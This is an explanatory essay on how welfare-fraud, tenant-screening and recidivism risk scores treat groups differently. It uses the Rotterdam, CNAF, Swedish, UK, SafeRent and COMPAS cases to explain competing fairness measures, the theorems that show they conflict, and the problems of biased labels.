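About 30,000 people in Rotterdam receive welfare. From 2017 to 2021, the city used a model, built with the consulting firm Accenture, to rank them by their risk of fraud. The city referred the top tenth for investigation and typically investigated 1,000 to 1,500 people a year. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, spent nearly two years obtaining the model and its code. The city refused to release the training data but had accidentally included them in the source code of some charts it sent.

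The model used 315 inputs, including age, sex, neighbourhood, language skills and caseworkers' opinions, some about the claimant's appearance. It combined these in 500 decision trees. A tree was a series of up to nine questions, such as whether the claimant was a woman, and each path through it ended in a number. Each new tree corrected errors left by the earlier ones. The model added up a claimant's 500 numbers and converted the total into a score between 0 and 1.

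The training data covered about 12,700 people whom the city had already investigated, each labelled "yes fraud" or "no fraud". The "yes fraud" label included people who had made an honest mistake on a form.

The model was also only 50 per cent better than choosing people at random, according to the city's own evaluation. In random checks, about 21 per cent of claimants had broken some rule, so 1,000 random investigations would find about 210 violations. If the model chose the 1,000 people, investigators would find about 315 violations, and the other 685 people would be investigated needlessly.

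The reporters ran two tests on every input. The first compares groups as they are. If d = 1 means that a person scores in the top tenth, men and women pass when

P(d = 1 | woman) = P(d = 1 | man)

A gap here may come from sex or from something that goes with it, such as age. The second test therefore holds all other characteristics, C, fixed:

P(d = 1 | woman, C = c) = P(d = 1 | man, C = c)

The reporters changed one trait at a time, much as the CV studies changed only the name. For gender, they made two copies of the data, set everyone to "man" in one and "woman" in the other, and scored both.

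Language had a large effect in both tests. People who had not passed the city's Dutch requirement were almost twice as likely to be in the top tenth as people who had. With everything else fixed, they were still more than 1.5 times as likely. About 20 inputs concerned language. When the reporters changed all the measures of Dutch proficiency together, people with poor Dutch were 2.22 times as likely to get a high score as people with good Dutch.

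Parents appeared in the top tenth almost 1.7 times as often as expected from their numbers. But giving everyone one child while changing nothing else produced a factor of only 1.09, so most of the gap seems to come from things that accompany parenthood, such as a past relationship.

For sex, the pattern was the reverse. Women scored 0.01 higher than men on average, and the difference grew to almost 0.02 when only sex changed. Other characteristics of the women in the data, perhaps better Dutch, partly offset the penalty for being female. Overall, women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be flagged.

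People with financial trouble were more than twice as likely to reach the top tenth of scores as people without it. Everyone in the data was already on welfare, so this gap cannot be explained by the city scoring only claimants. Combining traits made the differences larger, and a profile of a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to get a high score as a profile of a single Dutch man. Some of these invented profiles may be unrealistic, though, because changing one trait can produce combinations such as a 65-year-old with a toddler.

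#### Faults in the sample

Age was by far the most important input, and younger people scored higher. The training data contained only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880, so the model had almost no examples of the people it scored most harshly.

About half the people in the sample had a violation on record, compared with 21 per cent in the random checks. This surplus would not change anybody's rank if it raised all scores equally. The danger was that the city had chosen people to investigate in different ways, through random checks, anonymous tips and themed investigations, which might cover all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. If tips uncover more violations than themed investigations do, and a larger share of the women than of the men came from tips, the model will score women as riskier even if they are not. This is the selective-labels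 problem with several kinds of selection mixed together.

The city could have noticed some of this. Its code included a script that checked whether people of a particular sex, age, district or relationship status were over-represented in the top tenth. The internal handbook did not mention the script, and Rotterdam confirmed that it had not used it. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that anyone who examined the input categories against the history of Dutch welfare could have identified the biases before the model went into use.

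#### What the missing labels left open

Rotterdam withheld the labels, so the reporters knew who scored high but not who had broken the rules. They could not test whether women and men with the same score were equally likely to have broken the rules, or whether the model wrongly flagged one group more often. Their results show that the model treated groups differently, but not how much of that difference matched real differences in violations.

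The city accepted the overall findings and said its own tests had reached similar conclusions. It changed the model's set of inputs four times before suspending the model in 2021, and came to regard the Dutch-language inputs as an unacceptable proxy for migrant background. WIRED, which investigated the system with Lighthouse Reports, adds that outside auditors had found that citizens could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them.

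### More data, and scores only for claimants

Rotterdam could use 315 inputs because people on welfare have to tell the city so much about themselves. In France, inspectors may also question a claimant's neighbours and employer, and agencies can demand bank statements directly from the bank, according to *La lutte contre la fraude aux prestations sociales* (2026), a report by the Défenseur des droits, France's rights ombudsman. A former inspector told the digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net (2026) that colleagues commonly phone police contacts to ask what is on file about a claimant, and that some note the number plates outside a single mother's home to find out whether she has a partner. This is one person's account, and the group is suing over the practice. In Britain, a law passed in December 2025 lets the government require banks to look for signs of ineligibility in accounts that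 receive certain benefits.

This makes it easier to score claimants, but a larger file does not by itself produce a higher score. In the American mortgage data, low-income applicants were at a disadvantage because their files contained too little information. France's family-benefits agency uses a model with at most 17 inputs, and the model still gives low earners higher scores.

The choice of whom to score matters more. The Défenseur des droits found that the fraud algorithm France's national health insurer uses for members of the public covers only people who receive subsidised top-up insurance, which is reserved for those on low incomes. Each check starts with a request to the banks for 12 months of statements for everyone in the household. About 8 per cent of checks find an anomaly. The insurer ruled out any risk of discrimination without analysing that risk.

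An audit inside such a system could not reveal the problem, because even if the algorithm flagged every kind of insured person at the same rate, everyone it flagged would be poor. The important decision comes before anyone trains a model, when a government chooses which programmes to police most closely. The American tax authority made a similar decision when it looked for wrongly claimed credits instead of all unpaid tax.

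### When the features record hardship

France's family-benefits agency, CNAF, is a better place to test whether the model's features themselves single out poor people. It pays 13.8 million households, including financially comfortable families with children and people with no income. It also trains its model on random checks, so the way it chose past investigations cannot have distorted the labels.

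CNAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026) describes the model that CNAF introduced in January 2026. The model targets overpayments that total at least €600 and have lasted at least six months. In a random sample of 12,000 cases, 18 per cent had such an overpayment, but the share depended heavily on income.

| Income as a multiple of the minimum wage | Share of the sample | Share with a large, long overpayment |
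|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 15% |
| Under 0.4 | 12% | 26% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 6% | 23% |
| 0.6 to 1 | 16% | 26% |
| 1 to 1.5 | 11% | 24% |
| 1.5 to 2 | 7% | 15% |
| 2 or more | 20% | 4% |

Low earners have more of these overpayments than well-paid people, so an accurate model will flag them more often. But people with no income have fewer overpayments than people with a small income. The overpayments seem to come from having a small income that varies from month to month, together with benefits that depend on declaring it correctly.

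Income below 1.5 times the minimum wage has little direct effect on the model's score. Most of the effect comes from the benefits a household receives. The model represents this effect with odds ratios, which multiply the odds that a household has a target overpayment. Suppose a household starts with a 10 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 9. If it receives more than €250 a month of the *prime d'activité*, a top-up for low-paid workers, the model for periods before France introduced pre-filled income forms multiplies its odds by 2.7, which raises its chance to 23 per cent. If its benefits total between €200 and €1,400 a month, the model multiplies the odds by another 1.5, which raises the chance to 31 per cent.

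Of the households that received the most from this top-up, 42 per cent had a target overpayment. CNAF attributes this to quarterly declarations, the many kinds of income that people must report, and confusion about which ones count. Only 6 per cent of cases managed by a professional guardian had a target overpayment, which the agency says is because somebody helps these people with their forms. They probably differ from other claimants in other ways too, but the comparison suggests that part of the "risk" is the difficulty of the paperwork. The state could make the paperwork easier for everyone, and it began to do so with the pre-filled forms, which CNAF expects to cut errors considerably.

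The target also gives higher scores to people who depend on benefits. A household that receives €50 a month would have to be overpaid its whole benefit for a year to reach €600, while one that receives €1,000 a month could reach it with a modest error. The target also leaves out underpayments, although they make up a quarter of the money that CNAF's checks correct. The agency replies that only 10 per cent of underpayments remain uncorrected after two years, compared with 60 per cent of overpayments. That is a fair reason to look for overpayments first, but it results in a model designed to find the errors whose correction costs claimants money.

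CNAF concedes that the model inherently targets low-income households more than richer ones, but says this is unavoidable because the benefits most prone to error are means-tested. Whether the disparity is a design mistake depends on what a simpler method would achieve. The agency plans to compare the model with random selection and with checking the households that receive the most money.

### What other agencies measured, and how they replied

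*Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) describes a model that the Dutch tax authority used from 2013 to score childcare-benefit applications by their risk of being inaccurate. The authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and demanded back entire allowances, often tens of thousands of euros, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. Lighthouse Reports notes that it remains unclear how much the model contributed, because it was only one of the ways officials chose parents to investigate. One input was whether the applicant was a Dutch national. The authority said it needed nationality to check entitlement, but the Dutch data protection regulator replied that residence status would have been enough, called the processing discriminatory and fined the authority €2.75 million in 2021. Intent is disputed here more than in the other cases. Someone chose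 nationality as an input, so the model treated foreigners differently by design, but that does not establish that anyone wished to harm them. In 2022 the government admitted institutional racism at the tax authority, which can exist without such a wish. The authority has abandoned the model, but the state's compensation scheme for parents continued for years afterwards.

CNAF told reporters that it had never audited its earlier model for bias, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Fifteen organisations challenged that model in October 2024 before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. CNAF removed sex, nationality and address from the new version, but its own statisticians found in 2025 that some groups were still over-represented in the top 5 per cent of scores. La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en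 observations* (2026), the claimants' brief, lists these groups as single mothers, households with a member from outside the European Union, and people who earn less than the minimum wage. CNAF answered that its statisticians' study was not reliable enough to prove indirect discrimination. It also says that inspectors use other information and can depart from the ranking, but according to minutes quoted in the brief, they check almost every case in the top 1 per cent. The claimants say the model is meant to target people with low incomes, while CNAF says this targeting results from looking for overpayments. The agency published the new model's code in January 2026, and the case was still pending in April, according to the Défenseur des droits.

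Sweden's social insurance agency, Försäkringskassan, used a model to score parents who claimed a benefit for staying at home with a sick child. In 2024, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet analysed about 6,000 cases the agency had investigated in 2017, some chosen by the model and some at random. The records included the outcome of each check, so the reporters could run the tests that were impossible in Rotterdam. The model disproportionately flagged women, people with a foreign background, low earners and people without a degree, and it also tended to flag them wrongly more often. Working parents at all income levels claim this benefit, so the fact that the agency scores only claimants cannot by itself explain the gap for low earners. Försäkringskassan said that the system complied with Swedish law and that people entitled to the benefit would receive it whether or not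 the model flagged them. It had also rejected an earlier critical report by the government's inspectorate. Computer Weekly reported in November 2025 that the agency had stopped using the model while the Swedish data protection authority was examining it.

In the United Kingdom, the Department for Work and Pensions has used machine learning since 2022 to look for fraud in requests for advances, which are loans to people waiting for their first payment of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. The department's internal analysis from February 2024 found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the document under freedom of information law, and the Guardian reported on it that December. The department had blacked out which groups fared worse, and it had not tested for race or sex. It saw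 no immediate concern about discrimination, because an official always makes the final decision. Figures for how often officials overrule the model would make this argument more convincing. The department was still using the model in 2025 and has not announced that it will stop.

### SafeRent and applicants with housing vouchers

Poor people also get scored when they apply to rent a home. SafeRent Solutions, an American company, gives landlords a score for each prospective tenant. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, applied for a flat in 2021 with a good reference from a long-term landlord and a government housing voucher. The management company turned her down because of her score. She and others sued SafeRent in 2022.

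They alleged that the score relied on credit history and debts unrelated to rent but ignored vouchers, which on average pay more than 73 per cent of the rent. If the rent were $2,000 a month, a voucher covering 73 per cent would pay $1,460 and the tenant would owe $540. Someone who has missed credit card payments may well be a risky tenant at $2,000 but a much safer one at $540, particularly since a public agency pays the landlord the rest.

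The plaintiffs argued that the scores had a disparate impact on Black and Hispanic applicants, who hold vouchers more often and have lower credit scores on average. SafeRent denied wrongdoing but settled for about $2.3 million in November 2024. For five years, it may not give landlords a score for applicants with vouchers unless independent experts have validated the score for voucher holders. The settlement ended the case before trial, so no court decided whether the scores were poor predictors for this group. SafeRent never published its formula, and it is unclear whether machine learning produced it.

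### What a wrong flag costs

When Louis tried to appeal, the management company told her it did not accept appeals and could not override the result. She eventually found another flat for about $200 a month more. An applicant with savings might have offered a larger deposit or paid a lawyer to write a letter.

Benefit claimants can lose much more. In Rotterdam, some investigations involved only documents, but in others officials visited people's homes and reportedly counted their toothbrushes. Small errors led to benefit cuts and large repayment demands. Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm* found that hundreds of people with high scores had lost their benefits altogether since 2018, though that figure includes people who had broken the rules.

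Even a correct flag can cause hardship for someone with no savings. CNAF's model is designed to detect overpayments of €600 or more, while a single person in its sample receives about €560 a month in basic income support. A household on twice the minimum wage could repay €600 from a fraction of one month's pay.

Procedures can make a wrong flag harder to correct. If an official at one of the local French offices suspects fraud after checking documents, the case goes to a fraud department with an internal note, and the claimant is not told about the referral or the note. The Défenseur des droits found that the claimant can reply later, but that the fraud departments rely heavily on the first official's findings and rarely question them.

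These accounts of procedures and individual cases make it very plausible that wrong flags hurt poor people more, but they do not measure the difference. The greater harm also does not explain why a model would flag poor people more often, unless the unchallenged decisions are used as training labels. That could have happened in Rotterdam, which retrained its model every year on the results of its investigations, including any wrong findings that claimants accepted because appealing was too difficult.

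## Which statistics show that a group is treated worse?

In Rotterdam, reporters could count how often the welfare-fraud model gave women or parents a high score. In Sweden, reporters also knew the outcome of each check, so they could count how often the model there flagged people who had broken no rules. A system can look fair on one of these statistics and unfair on the other. Most disputes about fairness involve one or more of five measures.

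### Five measures and whose complaint each expresses

The hypothetical benefits office flagged 60 of 200 claimants born abroad and 90 of 800 other claimants. It had overpaid 20 of those born abroad, and flagged 15 of those 20. It had overpaid 80 of the others, and flagged 45 of those 80. In the formulas below, Y = 1 means a claim contains an overpayment, D = 1 means the model flags it, S is the model's score and A is the claimant's group. A system satisfies a measure if the probability in its formula is the same for every group a.

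- Equal selection rates: P(D = 1 | A = a). The office flags 30 per cent of claimants born abroad and 11 per cent of the others. The complaint comes from the whole group, which bears more investigations than its numbers would suggest. Nobody has to know who was really overpaid to make it.
- Equal false positive rates: P(D = 1 | Y = 0, A = a). Among people the office paid correctly, it flags 45 of 180 born abroad (25 per cent) and 45 of 720 others (6 per cent). This is the complaint of an innocent person, whose chance of an investigation depends on where they were born.
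- Equal false negative rates: P(D = 0 | Y = 1, A = a). The office misses 25 per cent of overpayments to people born abroad and 44 per cent of the rest, so others more often get away with the same mistake. Where a flag brings help, the complaint belongs to people who needed the help and did not get it, like the patients whom the health-cost algorithm passed over.
- Equal false discovery rates: P(Y = 0 | D = 1, A = a). Of the people it investigates, 75 per cent of those born abroad and 50 per cent of the others turn out to be in the clear. People under investigation can complain that the office acted against them on weaker grounds. Many studies report the other side of this figure, the share of flags that are right, which statisticians call the positive predictive value (PPV).
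- Calibration: P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a), for every score s. The office's score of 40 per cent overstated the risk for people born abroad and understated it for the others, so an official who trusts it will be too suspicious of people born abroad.

The office fails all five. A real office would struggle to find this out, because the false positive and false negative rates depend on claims that nobody checked. Its investigation files alone would let it calculate only the selection rates, false discovery rates and calibration of scores above the threshold.

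### The four-fifths rule

American employers have long compared selection rates using a rule of thumb from Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) guidelines. The rule uses the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. A ratio below 0.8, or four fifths, counts as a sign of adverse impact.

A ratio can fall below 0.8 by luck, so Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, follow the commission's guidance and also require statistical significance. Let s₁ and n₁ be the selection rate and number of applicants in the most selected group, s₂ and n₂ the same figures for the other group, and q the selection rate of the two groups combined. The test statistic is

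z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[q(1 − q)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

If z is at least 1.96, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, at most 5 per cent of the time. Three hypothetical employers show how the two parts of the test can disagree.

| Women selected | Men selected | Impact ratio | z | Below 0.8? | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 0.60 | 1.3 | Yes | No |
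| 60 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 0.60 | 4.1 | Yes | Yes |
| 2,250 of 5,000 | 2,500 of 5,000 | 0.90 | 5.0 | No | Yes |

The small employer has a very low ratio, but two more women would have raised it to 0.8, and the gap could easily be chance. The large employer's gap is certainly not chance, and 250 more women would have got through at the men's rate, yet its ratio is high enough to satisfy the rule. Only the middle employer has both a ratio below 0.8 and a gap that is unlikely to be chance. Testing each job separately instead of pooling them all can also change the result.

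The four-fifths rule suits decisions in which selection is a benefit and fairly common, but it works badly for rare burdens such as tax audits. The American tax authority audited 3.00 per cent of Black claimants of the Earned Income Tax Credit and 1.04 per cent of other claimants, a rate almost three times as high. If avoiding an audit is treated as the favourable outcome, the rates become 97.00 and 98.96 per cent. The impact ratio is then 0.98, well above the rule's threshold of 0.8.

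The guidelines may not last much longer. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that they rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act. According to the National Law Review, the commission projected in its agenda that it would issue a final repeal of its own interpretive rules in November, effective January 2027. The calculation will still be useful for comparing selection rates.

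### The COMPAS dispute

The argument over which measure matters became famous in 2016 because of COMPAS, Broward County's 10-point score for the risk of reoffending. In *Machine Bias*, ProPublica reporters Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) accused it of bias against Black people. They opened with two arrests for petty theft. Brisha Borden, a Black 18-year-old with a juvenile record for misdemeanours, had taken a child's bicycle and scooter and scored 8. Vernon Prater, a white 41-year-old who had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, had shoplifted some tools and scored 3. Two years later, Borden had no new charges, and Prater was in prison for a warehouse burglary.

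Two cases prove little, but the reporters also obtained scores for more than 7,000 people and checked whether police arrested them again within two years. The counts below come from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which treats scores of 5 or more as predictions of reoffending. The last three rates are calculated from the counts.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
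|---|---|---|
| Score 5 or more, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Score 5 or more, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Score below 5, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Score below 5, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| False discovery rate | 37% | 41% |
| Selection rate | 59% | 35% |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |

ProPublica based its accusation on the false positive and false negative rates. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, rejected the charge in its *Response to ProPublica*, arguing that these statistics ignored the groups' different base rates and that its scales were equally accurate for both groups. Its main evidence was that a high score was right about equally often for Black and white defendants. The scores were also roughly calibrated. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues,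 2017) found that 61 per cent of Black defendants and 60 per cent of white defendants with a score of 7 reoffended.

ProPublica and the company behind COMPAS counted the same mistakes but divided them by different totals. COMPAS gave a high score to 805 Black defendants who had no new arrest. ProPublica divided them by all 1,795 Black defendants without a new arrest and got 45 per cent. The company's measure divides them by all 2,174 Black defendants with a high score, which gives 37 per cent. For white defendants, the two calculations give 23 and 41 per cent, so white defendants fare slightly worse by the company's measure.

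Longer criminal records account for some of ProPublica's gap but not all of it. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found that among defendants who were not arrested again, the odds of a high score were 2.6 times as great for Black defendants as for white ones. They were still 1.7 times as great after adjustment for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge. She also calculated how such gaps could affect sentences under simple hypothetical rules. If a judge gave 12 months to everyone with a high score and nothing to the rest, the average sentence among people who would not be arrested again would be 5.4 months for Black defendants and 2.8 months for white ones.

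According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), ProPublica made a mistake in building its dataset that left it with too many reoffenders, and correcting it lowers the overall base rate of reoffending from 45.1 to 36.2 per cent. The correction changes the predictive values but barely changes the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's central finding still holds.

### Why the measures conflict

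Northpointe could not have satisfied both sides by improving COMPAS unless it made almost no mistakes, because of a mathematical identity that holds for any yes-or-no prediction.

Take a group of N people with a base rate p, so that Np of them have the outcome. The tool finds a share 1 − FNR of these, where FNR is the false negative rate, which makes Np(1 − FNR) correct flags. If a share PPV of all flags is right, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every right one. Dividing the wrong flags by the N(1 − p) people without the outcome gives the false positive rate:

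FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Now suppose that a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.4 in two groups of 1,000 people.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 20% |
| People with the outcome | 500 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 300 | 120 |
| Wrong flags | 200 | 80 |
| People without the outcome | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 10% |

Group 1 has more people the tool is meant to find, so the tool makes more correct flags there, and wrong flags rise in proportion. Group 1 also has fewer innocent people for those wrong flags to fall on. An innocent member of group 1 is thus four times as likely to be flagged as an innocent member of the other group, although the tool is equally reliable in both groups by the other two measures.

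Chouldechova draws the general conclusion. If the base rates differ and the PPV is the same in both groups, the false positive and false negative rates cannot both be equal. Strictly, this needs an exception for a tool whose flags are always right. Such a tool has a false positive rate of zero in every group, and it can miss the same share of cases in each. (A tool whose flags are always wrong escapes too, but nobody would want it.)

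A designer can choose which equality to give up. If COMPAS kept the same PPV for both races and lowered the false positive rate for Black defendants to that of white ones, it would miss about 70 per cent of the Black defendants who reoffend, compared with 28 per cent in ProPublica's data. Chouldechova prefers, at least in some cases, to let the PPV differ. If COMPAS's false positive and false negative rates for each group had matched its overall rates, its PPV would have been 67 per cent for Black defendants and 56 per cent for white ones. That difference is a real drawback, but many people would find it easier to accept than the gap in error rates that ProPublica found.

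Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores instead of flags. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups. In each group, a share v of the people with score v have the outcome.
- Balance for the negative class. People without the outcome have the same average score in both groups.
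- Balance for the positive class. People with the outcome have the same average score in both groups.

A scoring system can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. The proof is short. Calibration means that the scores in a group add up to the number of its members who have the outcome. Let x be the average score of people without the outcome and y that of people with it. The balance conditions make x and y the same in both groups, so for the two groups of 1,000,

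500x + 500y = 500

800x + 200y = 200

The first equation gives x + y = 1 and the second gives 4x + y = 1. Both hold only if x = 0 and y = 1, which means perfect prediction. With equal base rates, the two equations would be identical and have many solutions. The simplest is to give everyone the same score, which meets all three fairness conditions but is useless for telling people apart.

A system can come close to meeting all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the groups have nearly equal base rates. The same result applies to probabilities that a judge estimates without a computer. Equal average scores for whole groups, the counterpart of equal selection rates, are even harder to combine with the other conditions. When base rates differ, scores with equal group averages cannot be calibrated, and they cannot meet both balance conditions either.

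The benefits office overpaid both groups equally often, so these theorems do not justify treating the groups unequally. An organisation that cites the theorems in its defence should first show that its base rates differ.

### One threshold and different risks

Corbett-Davies and co-authors go further and argue that error rates are a poor test of fairness. They start from a rule that most people would call fair, which is to estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and then apply one threshold to everybody. Suppose the benefits office serves three districts with 1,000 claimants each, knows every claimant's true risk of an overpayment, and investigates everyone whose risk is above 40 per cent.

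| District | At 10% risk | At 30% risk | At 50% risk | Overpayments | Flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour | 500 | 0 | 500 | 300 | 500 | 36% |
| Market | 900 | 0 | 100 | 140 | 100 | 6% |
| Hill | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 300 | 0 | 0% |

The office treats people with the same risk the same way wherever they live, yet the false positive rates are very different. Harbour and Hill have the same base rate and differ only in how the risk is spread among their residents.

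Whether a threshold is fair depends on how it treats the people just above and just below it, but an error rate averages over everyone on one side. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. False discovery rates have the same weakness. If most flagged people in one district are only just above the threshold and those in another are far above the same threshold, more of the first district's flags will be wrong. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) examined 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that comparing success rates between groups could mislead in practice.

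Corbett-Davies and colleagues used data from Broward County to train their own model to predict arrests for violent crime, without race as a feature. They applied a single threshold that would detain 30 per cent of defendants overall, including 40 per cent of Black defendants and 18 per cent of white defendants. Among defendants who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it would detain 32 per cent of those who were Black and 14 per cent of those who were white. For each fairness measure they considered, the best rule that satisfied it while detaining the same number of people required different thresholds for different groups.

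| Requirement | Detainees below the single threshold | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of convictions | 10% | 4% |

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that requiring equal false positive rates can hurt both groups. Suppose society is willing to detain four people to prevent one violent crime, so that courts detain anyone whose risk is at least 25 per cent. Equalising false positive rates would require thresholds of about 31 per cent for Black defendants and 17 per cent for white defendants. (They print these two numbers the other way round, but their argument works only in this order.) Courts would then detain white defendants with a 20 per cent risk, although that is below the original threshold. They would release Black defendants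 with a 30 per cent risk, and the victims of any violence those defendants committed would often be Black too, because much violence happens between people who know each other.

A group's false positive rate can also improve without the group being treated better. In the example with two groups of 1,000, the tool flags 200 of the 500 innocent people in group 1. If police arrested another 500 innocent people from that group and the tool gave them low scores, the rate would fall from 40 to 20 per cent, but the group would be worse off. Corbett-Davies and Goel also found that they could equalise the false positive rates in Broward County by blurring the differences between low-risk and high-risk Black defendants until their scores were barely better than random.

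The critique convincingly limits what a gap in error rates can prove, but the gap is still harmful, because innocent Black defendants in Broward County would lose their freedom more than twice as often as innocent white defendants. One response is to change the threshold. Another, mentioned by Corbett-Davies and colleagues, is to supervise people outside jail. That would reduce the harm of every false positive without applying different standards to different races.

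The critique also depends on the risk estimates being as accurate as possible. Hill's residents might all have a risk of 30 per cent, or half might have a risk of 10 per cent and half 50 per cent, as in Harbour, but the office never collected the information that would tell them apart. The scores are calibrated either way, but in the second case the office investigates Harbour's high-risk claimants and not Hill's, who have the same risk. A prejudiced official could leave out such information on purpose, like the bank that judged applicants by neighbourhood alone, and Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that nobody could detect this from the scores and outcomes. An auditor also needs to see which available features the designer left out.

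### Whether the base rates can be trusted

A more basic reply is that different base rates may come from biased records. COMPAS is supposed to predict reoffending, but the data only show arrests. Chouldechova notes that American police cleared only 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes in the FBI figures she used. If police catch one group's offenders more often, that group will appear riskier than it is.

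Such records can even reverse the result of an audit. In a hypothetical example, two groups of 1,000 people each include 400 who reoffend. A tool flags 300 of the 400 in each group and 100 of the other 600, so its actual false positive rate is 17 per cent in both. Police patrol the first group heavily and catch three quarters of its reoffenders, whether or not the tool flagged them, but only half of those in the second group.

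| | Heavily policed group | Lightly policed group |
|---|---|---|
| True base rate | 40% | 40% |
| Recorded base rate | 30% | 20% |
| True false positive rate | 17% | 17% |
| Recorded false positive rate | 25% | 31% |

An auditor with only the arrest records would conclude that the tool was harsher on the lightly policed group, because more of the reoffenders it flagged in that group were never arrested and so are counted as not reoffending. A designer who tried to correct this by flagging fewer people in that group would create a real disparity against the heavily policed one. Any measure that uses the outcome has the same faults as the label, which is why the health-cost algorithm passed a test based on costs.

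Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that this problem has no easy solution, but suggest predicting arrests for violent offences, which researchers believe are less affected by police bias. In Broward County, police rearrested 21 per cent of Black defendants and 12 per cent of white defendants for such offences. These figures make it more likely that some of the difference between the groups is real, but they cannot show how much, because more than half of violent crimes go unsolved.

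Even a real difference between groups may have unjust causes, such as bad schools or past discrimination. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that accurately identifying such a difference does not make an algorithm unfair. That seems right about the algorithm, but neither their argument nor any error rate determines whether a court or an agency should act on the difference.

### Individuals, causes and overlapping groups

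All five measures are based on averages, so a system can do well on them while treating individuals arbitrarily. If the benefits office picked 15 per cent of claims at random, ignoring everything about each claim, the selection, false positive and false negative rates would be equal in every group, whatever the base rates.

In 2012 Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a stricter idea, individual fairness, which requires a system to treat similar people similarly. Someone first has to define how similar two people are for the task, and most of the dispute about fairness then becomes a dispute about that definition. For example, people may disagree about whether two claimants with the same average income are similar if one's income varies more than the other's.

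Causal definitions are based on whether a person's group affected the decision. The Rotterdam reporters tested this in a simple way by changing only the recorded sex. A fuller test would also change whatever a person's sex had influenced, such as working hours, and the designer would have to decide which of these influences are legitimate.

It is hard to decide neutrally which factors to adjust for when comparing groups. *A broader view of discrimination*, a textbook chapter, discusses a study that current and former Uber employees helped to write. Women who drove for Uber earned 7 per cent less an hour than men. The study traced the whole gap to experience, speed and where people drove, and found no discrimination in any of these. The chapter argues that women might gain less experience because harassment by passengers drives them away, and might avoid lucrative areas because those are less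 safe for them. Both sides can accept the same numbers and still disagree about which causes of the gap count as discrimination.

Equal averages for large groups can also hide unequal treatment of the smaller groups inside them. Suppose an office flags 20 of 100 Black women, 10 of 100 Black men, 10 of 100 white women and 20 of 100 white men. It flags 15 per cent of each race and 15 per cent of each sex, so comparing people by race alone or by sex alone would show no difference. Yet it flags Black women twice as often as Black men or white women.

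Checking every combination of characteristics quickly leaves too few people in each group. Two sexes, five ethnic groups, four age bands and disability status make 80 groups, so a sample of 2,000 has an average of 25 people in each. If the office flags 4 of the 25, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 35 per cent. Error rates are even less certain, because each is calculated only from the group members who had the outcome or only from those who did not.

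Running many tests also produces false alarms. At the usual 5 per cent level, 80 tests of a perfectly fair system would produce about four. Statisticians can correct for this by requiring stronger evidence from each test. When Bommasani and colleagues did so for the hiring company pymetrics, the share of positions with adverse impact against Black applicants fell from 17.6 to 10.6 per cent. The correction removes false alarms but probably misses some real disparities, particularly in small groups. An auditor with little data could choose in advance the subgroups most at risk, such as Black women in face recognition, and collect more cases for them.

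### Choosing a measure

A system usually cannot satisfy every measure, so someone has to choose among them, as Amsterdam did for its welfare-fraud model. It is sensible to start with what happens to the people the system flags. The false positive rate describes the burden on innocent people if a flag leads to an investigation or jail, while the false negative rate matters more if a flag leads to medical care. Calibration is close to a minimum requirement for a score that officials will read as a probability, but it is too easy to satisfy to be the only test. If nobody trusts the recorded outcomes, selection rates may be the only usable figures, but a difference between groups needs an explanation before it counts as evidence of unfairness.

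Recent research is more useful for estimating what a decision-maker gives up by adopting a fairness measure than for choosing the measure. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) studies yes-or-no decisions by mapping the Pareto frontier, the set of decision rules that can't be made fairer without becoming less effective at the decision-maker's goal, or more effective without becoming less fair. The table for Broward County gives a rough idea of this trade-off, since it shows how much extra crime would result from each kind of equality.

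A rule may also lie off the frontier, meaning that either fairness or accuracy could be improved without reducing the other. The benefits office's model is an example when fairness is measured by selection rates. With different features, the office could flag both groups equally often without finding fewer overpayments or investigating more people. It can make this change without first deciding how much accuracy to give up for fairness.

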